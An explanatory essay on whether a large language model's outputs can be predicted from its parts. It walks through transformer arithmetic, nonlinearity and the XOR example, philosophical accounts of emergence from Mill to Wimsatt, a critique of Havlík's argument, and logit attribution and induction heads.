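# Can a large language model's outputs be predicted from its parts? Nonlinearity, prediction and emergence

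## What are the parts of a language model, and what makes it nonlinear?

Some philosophers and computer scientists hold that a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is not the sum of its parts. They think so because nobody can predict all of its outputs from those parts.

The parts of a language model are completely known. The model is a long but fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, on millions or billions of stored numbers called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights over a huge body of text until the model predicts the next word well. After training they stay fixed. Anyone who has the weights can work out what any artificial neuron, the smallest computing unit in the network, will do with any input. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) accept this in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*,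 but still regard the behaviour of the whole as hard to predict from these well-understood pieces. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, makes the stronger claim that there is no analytical way to get from the behaviour of every single neuron to the behaviour of the model, which he attributes to nonlinear interactions between neurons. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes capabilities that arise from interactions inside the model and that no one can foresee from the individual components.

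Statements of this kind conflate being the sum of the parts with being predictable from them. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, starts from the old saying that the whole is more than the sum of its parts, and takes this to mean that the whole's behaviour is hard to predict from the parts. That is a natural reading, but adding up the parts is different from predicting how the whole will behave. The word *prediction* is also vague here. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) lists the meaning of "cannot be predicted" among the first questions raised by talk of emergence. The claim has at least four readings, and testing any of them requires knowing what the parts are and how they fit together.

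### One token's path through the model

Almost all large language models are transformers, the network design that *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces as standard for these models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "Ralph" with a space in front of it may be a single token, while without the space it splits into "R" and "alph".

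In *Transformers*, Wollowski (2024) uses the text "Thanks for all the" to show how a model assigns a probability to "fish" as the next word. We assume that each word is one token and follow the last one, "the".

The program begins by replacing the token "the" with a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. It looks up the embedding in a table with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) studies small models with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An embedding has 1,024 numbers in GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model, and can have tens of thousands in large models. Many models add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text.

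The embedding is the starting value of what researchers call the residual stream: a running vector, one for each token position, to which every later component adds its output. The stream does no computing of its own. At any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the layers below have added. A layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by a multilayer perceptron or MLP. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, and writing x for the stream, h₁, h₂ and so on for the heads and m for the MLP, one layer does this:

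x′ = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …

x″ = x′ + m(x′)

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. From the stream at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the stream vector by a matrix of weights. To update "the", it takes the query at "the" and forms the dot product with the key at every position up to and including its own (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add). After division by a constant, these scores go through the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

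softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

The results are positive and add up to 1, so the head can use them as attention weights to average the values. It multiplies the average by one more matrix and adds the product to the stream at "the". A head that gives "Thanks" a weight of 0.9 therefore adds mostly information from "Thanks".

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple function σ to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

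m(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The W's and b's are weights, and σ is the activation function. Each entry in the middle is a neuron. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) notes that the middle is four times as wide as the stream in GPT-2, which gives GPT-2 Medium 4,096 neurons in each of its 24 layers. Balogh also notes that the MLPs hold about two thirds of each layer's weights.

Normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. In text-generating models, a normalised copy of the stream usually feeds each attention layer and each MLP, with one more normalisation after the last layer, as shown in lecture slides from LUMS (2026), a university in Lahore. Older models such as Google's BERT normalise after each addition instead.

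After the stream at "the" has passed through every layer (GPT-3 has 96), a final matrix turns it into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits to probabilities, and a decoding rule picks a token, say "fish". The program appends the token to the text and runs the calculation again on "Thanks for all the fish", so an answer of several hundred words takes several hundred rounds.

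"The parts" of a language model can mean its attention heads, MLP layers or single neurons. Many researchers prefer to study learned features, which are directions in the space of activations that stand for something recognisable, such as a language or a place. These features are not separate components of the model's architecture. An argument about the whole and its parts can lead to different conclusions depending on which kind of part is meant.

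### Linear, affine, and what happens to a stack of layers

A function f is linear if it meets two conditions:

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

f(cx) = c f(x)

A grocery bill is linear in the quantities bought. The bill for two baskets together is the sum of their separate bills, and buying three times as much of everything triples the bill. A flat delivery charge makes the bill affine, which means a linear function plus a constant. For vectors, an affine function has the form f(x) = Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b is a fixed vector.

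Strictly speaking, even an affine function isn't additive, since the sum of two separate bills counts the delivery charge twice. But the error is the same for every pair of baskets, and subtracting it gives f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) − f(0). Elhage and colleagues remove such constants by adding an entry to the vector that always equals 1 and moving b into the matrix. For this reason, people who call a network's layers "linear" often mean affine. Below, "nonlinear" means not even affine.

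What makes nonlinearity so important for neural networks is the fate of a stack without it. Let one layer compute 2x + 1 and let the next multiply its input by 3 and add 4. Together they compute 3(2x + 1) + 4, or 6x + 7, and a single layer could have done that. Balogh writes out the same step for the two matrices of an MLP whose activation function has gone:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

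The right-hand side is one matrix and one constant, and any further layers merge into it in the same way. This also holds with a residual stream. Adding a layer's output to its input gives x + (Ax + b) = (I + A)x + b, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, and this is affine again. However many layers such a network has, it can compute only what a single affine layer could.

Removing the nonlinear parts would severely limit a language model. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the logits. At best, it can approximate how often one token follows another, so that "Barack" raises the score of "Obama". By the algebra above, a 96-layer model without its attention, normalisation and activation functions could do no more than this, however many weights it had.

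### Where the nonlinearity sits

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer is linear or affine, with only a few exceptions. The linear or affine steps include looking up the embeddings, computing the queries, keys and values, adding to the residual stream, and the final projection to the logits.

Attention is nonlinear for two reasons. A softmax produces the attention weights, and a head multiplies quantities that all depend on its input: queries by keys, and the resulting weights by values. Even without softmax and normalisation, doubling every vector in the stream would double the queries, keys and values, so the head's output would grow eightfold. If the attention weights are held fixed, however, the head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads. Elhage and colleagues show this with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record all its attention weights, then run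 again with the weights fixed at those values. In their simplified models, which have no MLP layers and no normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

The activation function makes the MLP nonlinear. The simplest one in common use is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. It is nonlinear because applying it to a sum can give a different result from applying it to each number and then adding. For example, ReLU(1 − 1) is 0, but ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

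Normalisation subtracts the mean, which is a linear operation, and then divides by the standard deviation, which makes it nonlinear. Doubling a vector also doubles its standard deviation, so the division cancels the doubling, and f(2x) equals f(x), where a linear function would give 2f(x). Normalisation therefore rescales each component's contribution to the stream by an amount that depends on all the other contributions.

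These three are not equally hard to deal with. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (Mickus, Paperno and Constant, 2022), a study of BERT, points out that attention weights and normalisation factors are single numbers that scale vectors. Once those numbers are given, what remains is a weighted sum. Only the activation function inside the MLPs can't be treated this way, and the paper calls it the one bottleneck that keeps a transformer's output from being a linear combination of simpler terms. The paper also notes that the scaling factors depend on the earlier contents of the stream, so a formula that treats them as constants holds for only one input at a time. How much trained models use their nonlinear steps has to be measured, and it varies a great deal by layer and by model.

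Two more nonlinear steps follow the last layer. One is the final softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. If it were linear, its output for the sum of two inputs would equal the sum of its outputs for each input. This is impossible because softmax outputs always total 1, while the sum of two such outputs totals 2. Equal increases in a logit also have less effect as the token's probability approaches 100%. If there are only two candidate tokens and their logits are equal, each has a probability of 50%. Raising one logit by 2 increases that token's probability to 88%, and raising it by another 2 increases it only to 98%.

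The decoding rule then turns the probabilities into one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so a tiny change earlier in the computation can change the output abruptly. If "fish" leads "help" by a thousandth of a logit, such a change can swap the words, and the model then computes every later token from a different text. Most chat products draw the token at random in proportion to the probabilities, with settings that flatten or sharpen the distribution (temperature) or cut off its unlikely end (top-k and top-p). This randomness is unrelated to nonlinearity. Havlík insists on unpredictability but agrees that a trained network with fixed weights in theory gives the same output for the same input, and that designers add the randomness deliberately.

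### A network with two neurons

The link between nonlinearity and prediction is easiest to examine in a network small enough to check by hand. Exclusive-or is the function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No affine function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b can compute it. The output for (0, 0) must be 0, so b must be 0. The outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) must be 1, so both w's must be 1. The output for (1, 1) is then 2, but it should be 0. The best affine fit by least squares, calculated in the exercise notebook *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, gives 0.5 for every input, so it is useless for predicting the function's output.

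Two ReLU neurons are enough to solve the problem. Cinar and Gaussier (2017), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, reproduce the solution from the deep learning textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

| x₁ | x₂ | First neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | Second neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
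| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If f is the function the network computes, then f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) = 2, but f(1, 1) = 0. So f is not additive, and a constant term doesn't explain the difference, because f(0, 0) = 0. Someone who knew only what each input does when the other is off, and added the two effects, would predict 2 instead of 0 when both are on.

Yet this network is completely predictable. The table's four rows cover every case. If the inputs can be any real numbers, the output is still easy to predict because it depends only on their sum, s = x₁ + x₂, and follows three straight pieces: 0 when s is below 0, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is above 1.

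In every row, the output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's, so it is a weighted sum of the neurons' values, though not of the inputs. The nonlinearity changes the output for only one of the four inputs. With both ReLUs deleted, the formula reduces to 2 − x₁ − x₂, which is wrong only at (0, 0), where it gives 2.

Failing to add up is therefore different from being unpredictable. A quantity that does add up can also be unpredictable. The total of two dice is by definition the sum of its parts, but nobody can predict it before the throw.

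Unlike the four-row table, a table of a language model's outputs would be far too long to write out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible texts of two tokens and about 10 to the power of 4,699 texts of a thousand. A purely linear model with the same vocabulary would need just as many rows, so nonlinearity doesn't explain the table's size. A linear model's outputs can be calculated with a formula instead of a table, and so can a transformer's, although its formula, the forward pass, is much longer. An argument that a model is unpredictable because it is nonlinear therefore needs a further premise, for instance that no way of finding the output is much shorter than carrying out the forward pass.

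## What could it mean for a model to equal the sum of its parts?

Philosophers were arguing about wholes and sums long before anyone built a neural network, mostly over chemistry and living things. Their work, together with later work on computation, leaves four senses in which a language model might equal the sum of its parts:

- additivity: the output is the sum of what each part contributes separately;
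- derivability: the weights, the wiring and the input together fix the output, and someone who has them can compute it;
- prediction from isolated parts: what the parts do alone, or in other combinations, is enough to work out what the whole does;
- shortcut prediction: someone can know the output with much less computation than running the model takes.

A model can meet one of these and fail another, so an argument about one of them settles nothing about the rest.

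### Causes that add up

The classic statement of additivity is in John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* (1843), in the chapter *Of the Composition of Causes*. Mill uses the term Composition of Causes for any case in which the joint effect of several causes equals the sum of their separate effects. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up exactly where it would have if the forces had acted one after the other. The definition also covers causes with opposite effects. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the water level stays the same, but each has had its full effect.

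Chemistry was his main exception. Water shows none of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead isn't the sum of the tastes of acetic acid and lead.

In modern notation, Mill's principle is f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). He treats the old maxim that effects are proportional to their causes, or f(cx) = c f(x), as a special case. Twice the force lifts two equal bodies because it contains two forces that could each have lifted one. He observes that both principles fail at the same point. For example, no ratio connects the effects if some heat expands a body, twice as much melts it, and three times as much decomposes it. So saying that something isn't the sum of its parts, in Mill's sense, is very nearly saying that it is nonlinear.

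Mill thought that some such effects can be predicted, because their laws follow from the laws of the separate causes by a fixed rule. He called laws that appear only when causes combine "heteropathic". His examples include the chemist Berthollet's law that two dissolved salts exchange components whenever one of the possible products is insoluble. A chemist who knows this rule can predict the reaction, even though the result is not the sum of the salts' separate effects. Mill hoped that rules of this kind would make chemistry a deductive science. He was less hopeful about life, and thought that nobody could work out that a tongue can taste from the substances in it.

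Addition is also a narrower idea than most people have in mind when they call something a mere sum. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, replaces it with a broader one: a property of a whole is aggregative if it does not depend on how the parts are organised, and emergent if it does. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, gives four conditions that an aggregative property has to meet:

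1. Exchanging parts: rearranging the parts, or swapping some of them for equivalent ones, leaves the property unchanged.
2. Changing their number: adding or removing parts changes the amount of the property at most, and not its kind.
3. Taking apart and reassembling: splitting the system into groups of parts and putting them back together makes no difference.
4. No cooperation or inhibition: the parts do not help or hinder one another in producing the property.

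Mass meets all four conditions, but volume does not, because salt and water take up less room after mixing than before. Wimsatt also counts the total gain of a chain of amplifiers as aggregative, although it is a product rather than a sum. If four stages multiply a signal by A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄, the chain multiplies it by A₁ × A₂ × A₃ × A₄, whatever their order or grouping. This holds only if each stage is perfectly linear and the stages are connected in a row. Real amplifiers distort very weak and very strong signals, so the order of the stages matters.

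A transformer meets these conditions better within a layer than across layers. The heads of one layer all add their outputs to the same stream, so their order and grouping do not matter. Swapping the fifth and sixtieth layers will generally change the output, because each layer's input depends on the outputs of earlier layers. Normalisation also breaks the fourth condition, since it makes the size of each contribution depend on the others.

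The output of a language model is therefore not aggregative, but hardly any properties are. Mass is the only true aggregate in Wimsatt's table of examples, which also includes the stability of a pile of rocks. His standard case of emergence is an electronic oscillator. A coil, a capacitor and a resistor oscillate when connected in the right way to a voltage source, though none of them does so alone. We can still calculate the frequency from the properties of the components using circuit theory. Wimsatt defined emergence so that it would be compatible with a complete explanation in terms of parts.

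### Deduction, and parts studied on their own

Whether one can deduce the behaviour of a whole from its parts depends on which facts about the parts and which theory one starts with. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim made this explicit in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). They defined a property as emergent relative to a theory, a choice of parts and a list of the parts' attributes if one cannot use the theory to deduce the property from those attributes. A property can therefore stop being emergent when someone finds a better theory, even if the thing that has it stays the same.

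Suppose the parts are the neurons and attention heads, the attributes are their weights and connections, and the theory is the arithmetic of the forward pass. Together, these determine the logits for any input. Without the connections, they determine almost nothing, because the same neurons could form countless different networks. People who can use a model only through a company's interface have even less information. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* points out that they have to make assumptions about the low-level workings, some of which may be false.

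Deriving a model's output from its parts also requires exact arithmetic. Some fast computing methods round numbers slightly differently from run to run. Engineers can prevent this, but doing so slows the computation somewhat. If a chat product picks its tokens at random, the weights determine the probabilities, and anyone who also knows the random draws can derive the words.

C. D. Broad asked what someone who had never studied a whole could learn about it from its parts. In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) first describes an ideal he calls Pure Mechanism, with one kind of matter, one law by which particles affect each other in pairs, and one simple rule for combining the effects. Newtonian gravitation comes close, because the pull of many bodies on one is the vector sum of the pulls that each would exert by itself. Biologists who called themselves mechanists claimed only that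 a living body's behaviour follows from its structure and from the laws that its materials obey in isolation or in non-living combinations. Broad's emergentist denies that anyone could make this deduction, even with complete knowledge of the components and their arrangement. On this view, people could learn the law of the whole only by studying that whole or others like it.

Artificial neurons provide no evidence for this kind of emergence. A neuron computes the same function of its inputs whether it is alone or in a network of millions, so connecting neurons introduces no new law.

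In this respect a neural network is what the biologist Richard Levins called a composed system, such as an electrical circuit, in which each part can be completely specified by studying it in isolation. Levins's classification, which Wimsatt starts from, also includes evolved systems, whose subsystems have developed together and in which it may be unclear which parts are relevant. Trained networks are somewhat like evolved systems too, because training adjusts all the weights jointly and the features that researchers find useful often spread over many neurons.

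Researchers who want to predict a model from its parts usually measure the effect of each part. They ablate the part, which means they remove it or replace its output with a neutral value, and record what changes. The effects of ablating parts separately don't always add up to the effect of ablating them together. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the outputs of two earlier neurons and both equal 1. The result is 1. Setting either a or b to zero lowers it by 1. Adding these effects would give a fall of 2 when both are zero, but the result falls only by 1, to 0. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is called the interaction.

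In the two-neuron network for exclusive-or, by contrast, the effects of deleting each neuron add up. For the input (1, 1), the network's output is 0. Deleting the first neuron changes the output to −2, deleting the second changes it to 2, and deleting both leaves it at 0, as the sum of the separate effects predicts. Both examples contain nonlinear neurons, but only the earlier one, in which a neuron takes input from two others, shows an interaction. Whether experiments on parts predict a language model's outputs therefore depends on how large the interactions between those parts are, which we can't tell from the presence of an activation function.

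The range of the experiments also matters. Wimsatt warns against mistaking a locally valid approximation for one that is valid everywhere. Any smooth function looks linear close to a single point. Similarly, the effects of two attention heads might add on one narrow set of prompts but interact strongly on another.

### Getting the answer with less work

Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one by one takes 999 additions. The formula 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 is a shortcut that gives the same total, 500,500, in two steps. The fourth sense is about whether a comparable shortcut exists for language models.

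A stack of purely affine layers always has a shortcut, because it collapses into a single layer. Activation functions prevent this collapse, so nonlinearity does affect prediction here, but it rules out only this one method. The exclusive-or network, for example, is also nonlinear, yet its output depends only on the sum of its inputs.

Additivity doesn't guarantee a shortcut either. In Broad's example of gravitation, the forces add perfectly, and a simple formula gives the orbits of two bodies. For three or more, there is no comparably simple general formula, so astronomers usually calculate the paths in small time steps. They do this even though the system is derivable and the laws of its parts are the same in every combination.

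### Havlík's argument, step by step

The fullest case that language models exceed their parts is Havlík's. He develops it over several sections, and in order it comes to this:

1. Each neuron performs a simple operation that researchers fully understand.
2. Neurons interact nonlinearly, and the network owes both its abilities and its sensitivity to this.
3. There is no analytical way to get from the behaviour of every neuron to the abilities of the model.
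4. An ability that belongs to the whole, that no neuron has, and that nobody can deduce from the neurons is emergent.
5. Therefore the abilities of language models are emergent.

The first two premises are uncontroversial, and the fourth is close to a definition. Havlík supports the fourth with comparisons to physics, chemistry and biology, but a reader can accept it as his way of using the word. The conclusion depends on the third premise.

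In Havlík's example, a network's ability to recognise cats is spread over its weights. No single neuron or layer contains it, and no logical rule lets anyone check in advance whether the network will recognise the next picture. He adds that we also cannot infer what individual neurons do from what the model can do, and he calls the two levels "symmetrically irreducible". Similarly, he claims that no analytical method can unambiguously predict from the training data what a model will learn.

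He concedes that a trained network is deterministic. In terms of inputs and outputs, that puts it in the same class as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of step-by-step computation. But he says a person can trace a Turing machine rule by rule, whereas a network is a black box.

Neural networks differ less from ordinary programs than they seem to, because anyone with the weights can also trace a forward pass, one multiplication at a time. Being able to trace a program doesn't mean being able to predict its result, either. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Networks do differ in that the numbers at each step have no obvious meaning. That makes them hard to interpret, but a person can carry out a calculation correctly without knowing what its intermediate results stand for.

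### What "no analytical way" covers

Havlík's third premise conflates predicting a trained model's outputs from its weights with predicting, before those weights exist, which abilities training will produce. He explains the premise in terms of the abilities that a model "will possess", and soon turns to those it could learn from a given dataset.

Much of his evidence is about training. He discusses grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to solve new examples long after memorising the ones it was trained on, and abilities that larger models have and small ones lack. Even his most striking case of sensitivity involves a tiny change to one weight before training starts. None of this makes it harder to compute what a finished model will do with a prompt.

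The two questions can have opposite answers. Even if nobody can foresee what a training run will produce, anyone with the finished model's weights can compute its outputs. Conversely, a company could use scaling laws to forecast the overall quality of its next model quite well without knowing how that model will answer a single question. These laws, which Havlík cites, predict how a model's average performance improves with its size, its data and the computing power used to train it, over more than six orders of magnitude.

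Havlík makes a second shift, between denying that a network's behaviour can be derived from its parts and denying that there is a shortcut for predicting it. At one point he denies derivability, saying that there is no satisfactory way, even in principle, to deduce a network's ability to generalise from a detailed description of each neuron's activity. But he also relies on a comparison with cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules, and on Mark Bedau's notion of weak emergence, which applies to states that can be derived, but only by simulation and not by a shortcut.

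The premise also fails if "analytical" means "by means of a formula", because the forward pass is itself an enormously long formula. The premise has to mean that there is no *short* way to predict a model's abilities from its neurons, which can be true even if the model is deterministic.

Havlík's reply to the point about simulation is that the word is misleading for neural networks. He prefers "realisation" or "actualisation", because people who run a network only make its properties occur and don't infer them. The distinction has some merit, since a simulated storm produces no actual rain, whereas a second copy of a language model run on the same text produces an actual answer.

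But suppose an engineer runs a copy of the model at noon, with the same weights, text, arithmetic and random draws that a customer's copy will use at one o'clock. The engineer then knows the customer's answer an hour early, which most people would call a prediction. Havlík could object that a prediction must take less work than the thing it predicts, but that is shortcut prediction. His premise may well be true of many outputs in that sense. He would still need to argue that no method takes less work than running the model, and the nonlinearity of the neurons doesn't show that.

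His reply also repeats the confusion about training. He applies Bedau's idea to networks only as a hypothesis, in which the process that realises the abilities is the gradual adjustment of weights during learning. If he is right, people have to train a model to find out what it can do, but they might still be able to predict what the trained model will do.

A better defence of the premise would start by distinguishing an ability from an output. An ability covers an indefinite range of inputs, and a list of weights contains no description of cats or summaries. If a researcher defines the ability as a score on a test of a thousand questions, they can derive the score by running the model on each question and counting the correct answers. If the claim is that the model will recognise cats in pictures that nobody has taken yet, no feasible number of runs can prove it. Proving it would require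 a general account of what the network does, which researchers mostly don't have for large models. This serious gap in knowledge is the kind of emergence that Hempel and Oppenheim described, which lasts only as long as the theory is missing.

### Predictable neurons, surprising behaviour

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer make a more modest claim in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*. They call a system's behaviour emergent if it is *hard* to predict from the dynamics of its components, even when each component is predictable by construction, as neurons are.

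Their main example is copying. In 2017 engineers gave a summarising program a special mechanism for copying words from the source text, because names in a news story are often new to the program. Transformers had no such mechanism. Their designers let each position attend to every earlier one mainly to use parallel hardware efficiently, but researchers later noticed that the trained models copied anyway. The researchers then found attention heads that do the copying, and later others that continue more abstract patterns. These components explain at least part of a behaviour that nobody had designed.

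The three authors regard models as easier to study than any natural complex system, and they don't infer that models are irreducible. Unlike a neuroscientist studying a brain, a researcher studying a model can record every number at every step, has a complete theory of how each state leads to the next, can repeat an experiment exactly, and can alter a copy without damaging the original.

They also offer a way to measure how much a simple rule reveals about a model. Let M be the model's output and B a rule's prediction about some feature of it, for instance whether the text will get stuck repeating itself. The information that the rule provides is

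I(M; B) = H(M) − H(M | B)

where H(M) is the uncertainty about the output, measured in bits, and H(M | B) is the uncertainty that remains once the rule's prediction is known. A yes-or-no rule about repetition can supply one bit at most, while the exact wording of a long answer may involve hundreds. Prediction is therefore a matter of degree, and a person may foresee that a model will repeat itself without foreseeing a single word.

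For a model without randomness, the rule that provides the most information about its outputs is the model itself. Holtzman and colleagues call this case degenerate, since the rule predicts every output without explaining any of them. They look for rules that are short to state and still leave little uncertainty. Their measure shows why researchers can be dissatisfied even with a perfect derivation of every output. It doesn't settle how much computation a prediction needs, because a short program can run for years.

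### What would make each sense true

For a language model, the four senses call for different evidence, and so do their denials.

| Sense | What would make it true | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity | For a stated choice of parts and a stated quantity, such as a logit, the separate contributions add up to the whole | One case in which they do not |
| Derivability | The weights, wiring, input, rules of arithmetic and any random draws leave only one possible output | Two different outputs with all of these the same |
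| Prediction from isolated parts | Interactions are small, or regular enough to work out from single parts and other combinations | Large interactions that appear only in the combination one wants to predict |
| Shortcut prediction | A method gives the output, or a stated feature of it, for new inputs at a small fraction of the cost of running the model | Proof that every method costs about as much as running it |

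The last claim, that no shortcut can predict a model's outputs, is the hardest to establish. A single counterexample refutes additivity, but proving that there are no shortcuts requires ruling out methods that nobody has tried. Anyone making the claim also has to specify what is being predicted, since the next word, the exact text of a long answer and whether the model will refuse a request may take very different amounts of work to predict.

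## How much of a model's output is literally a sum?

The final vector in a transformer's residual stream is a sum, whatever the model has learned. The logits are also sums if we hold the scale factor in the final normalization fixed. The probabilities are not sums, and the effect of removing several parts of the model together usually differs from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

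### Splitting a logit into contributions

Let e be the embedding, let h₁, h₂ and so on be the outputs of all the heads in all the layers, and let m₁, m₂ and so on be the outputs of the MLPs. The final stream r at the last token is then

r = e + h₁ + h₂ + … + m₁ + m₂ + …

The last normalisation divides r by a number s that measures its size. In the version that Llama models use, s is the root mean square of the entries: square them, take the average, then take the square root. The final matrix has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Let w be the row for "fish", with the normalisation's learned scale multiplied in. The logit of "fish" is w · r / s. Because the dot product of w with a sum equals the sum of the dot products,

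logit = (w · e)/s + (w · h₁)/s + (w · h₂)/s + … + (w · m₁)/s + …

Researchers call this split direct logit attribution. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues derive it in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) for a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. They point out that the logits are linear in the layers' outputs only if s is held at its value from the actual run.

Suppose the stream has only two entries and three parts contribute to it. The row of weights is (2, 1) for "fish" and (1, 2) for "help".

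| Contribution | Vector | Adds to "fish" | Adds to "help" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | 4/5 = 0.8 | 5/5 = 1.0 |
| Head | (4, 1) | 9/5 = 1.8 | 6/5 = 1.2 |
| MLP | (2, −2) | 2/5 = 0.4 | −2/5 = −0.4 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 15/5 = 3.0 | 9/5 = 1.8 |

The root mean square of (7, 1) is √((49 + 1)/2), so s is 5. The contributions to "fish" add up to exactly 3, and the head supplies 1.8 of that. An attention layer's contribution is the sum of its heads' contributions, and an MLP's is the sum of its neurons' contributions plus a constant, so grouping the parts doesn't change the total, as Wimsatt's third condition for an aggregate requires.

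Probabilities don't split up like this, because a part's share can depend on the order in which we add the parts. "Fish" leads "help" by 1.2, which gives it a probability of 77% if there are no other candidates. The embedding accounts for −0.2 of that lead, the head for 0.6 and the MLP for 0.8. With s still held at 5, the embedding alone would give "fish" 45%. Adding the head raises this to 60%, and then adding the MLP raises it to 77%, so in this order the head adds 15 percentage points. If we add the MLP first, the probability goes from 45% to 65%, and the head then raises it to 77%, adding only 12 points.

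Each contribution multiplies the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by a fixed factor. Here the factors are about 0.82, 1.82 and 2.23, and their product is 3.3, the ratio of 77% to 23%. The gains in Wimsatt's chain of amplifiers multiply in the same way.

### An exact sum of dependent terms

Mickus and colleagues split BERT's output vectors in a similar way. BERT normalises after every addition, so they had to divide each contribution by the scaling factors of all the later normalisations. They grouped the contributions into four terms: the input embedding, the attention heads, the MLPs, and the constants that build up along the way. The four terms added up to BERT's output to within 0.0000001. By their measure of importance, in which the four shares total 100%, the input embedding's share falls to 4.5% by the last layer. The MLPs account for 40% or more in most layers, and the constants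 for as much as 23% of the final vector.

They warn that an exact sum doesn't make its terms independent. For example, a savings account's balance is exactly the opening deposit plus every later payment, yet each interest payment depends on the balance at the time. A smaller opening deposit would have earned less interest, so subtracting only the difference in the deposit from today's balance doesn't give what the balance would have been. Similarly, a transformer's later layers compute their contributions from a stream that contains the earlier layers' contributions.

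Writing something as a sum is also very easy. Mickus and colleagues mention that even ReLU(v) can be rewritten as v + ReLU(−v), a linear term plus a correction. This is exact for every number, but it only moves the nonlinearity into the second term. A sum helps someone predict the total only if they can find the terms without first computing the total.

Mickus and colleagues tested whether linear maps could replace the MLPs, since both ReLU and GELU are nearly linear for large positive inputs. They ran almost 900,000 tokens of European Parliament debates through the model and fitted the best linear map from each MLP's input to its output. The maps left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

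### Paths through a small model

Elhage and colleagues trace the sum back to the input tokens in their simplified models without MLPs or normalisation. Let E be the embedding table and U the final matrix, and let H₁ and H₂ be the combined action of the heads in layers 1 and 2 with their attention weights held fixed. Each layer adds its output to its input, so a two-layer model applies this to the tokens:

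U(1 + H₂)(1 + H₁)E = UE + UH₁E + UH₂E + UH₂H₁E

This step, called path expansion, turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path. UE is the direct path from a token to the logits. UH₁E and UH₂E go through one layer of heads, and UH₂H₁E goes through both. With 12 heads in each layer, the model has 1 direct path, 24 paths through one head and 144 through two. Each further layer multiplies the number of paths by 13, so the sum for a 96-layer model of this kind would still be exact, but it would have about 10¹⁰⁷ terms, too many to write out.

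In a one-layer model, by contrast, Elhage and colleagues could derive predictions directly from the weights. A head that promotes "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also mistakenly promote "bay" after "keep … in", because it multiplies its attention weight, which depends on how well "in" or "at" matches "keep", by its effect on each word's score, which depends only on "keep". The researchers often found such mistakes in the weights of single heads.

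One experiment measured how much the paths through two heads mattered in a trained two-layer model. Blocking those paths while holding the attention weights at their recorded values had little effect on the quality of the predictions. However, this test can't detect one important way in which the layers work together, because the attention weights in layer 2 depend on what layer 1 adds to the stream, and the test holds those weights fixed.

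The model's most important mechanism works in exactly this way. Elhage and colleagues call the second-layer heads involved induction heads. Suppose a text contains the words "blue kettle" and later comes to "blue" again:

1. At "kettle", a first-layer head attends to the position just before it and adds a vector to the stream that encodes "the previous token was *blue*".
2. At the second "blue", the induction head computes a query from "blue". Its key at "kettle" includes the vector from step 1, so query and key match, and "kettle" gets a large attention weight.
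3. The induction head copies "kettle" into the stream at the second "blue", which raises the logit of "kettle" as the next token.

Neither head can do this alone. The first-layer head gives the keys information about what came before each token, and the induction head moves that information from "kettle" to the position where the model needs it. A one-layer model can copy earlier words too, but only where they would be likely anyway, such as "kettle" after "boil the". Elhage and colleagues tested induction heads on a repeating sequence of random tokens, where statistics about which words usually follow others don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places.

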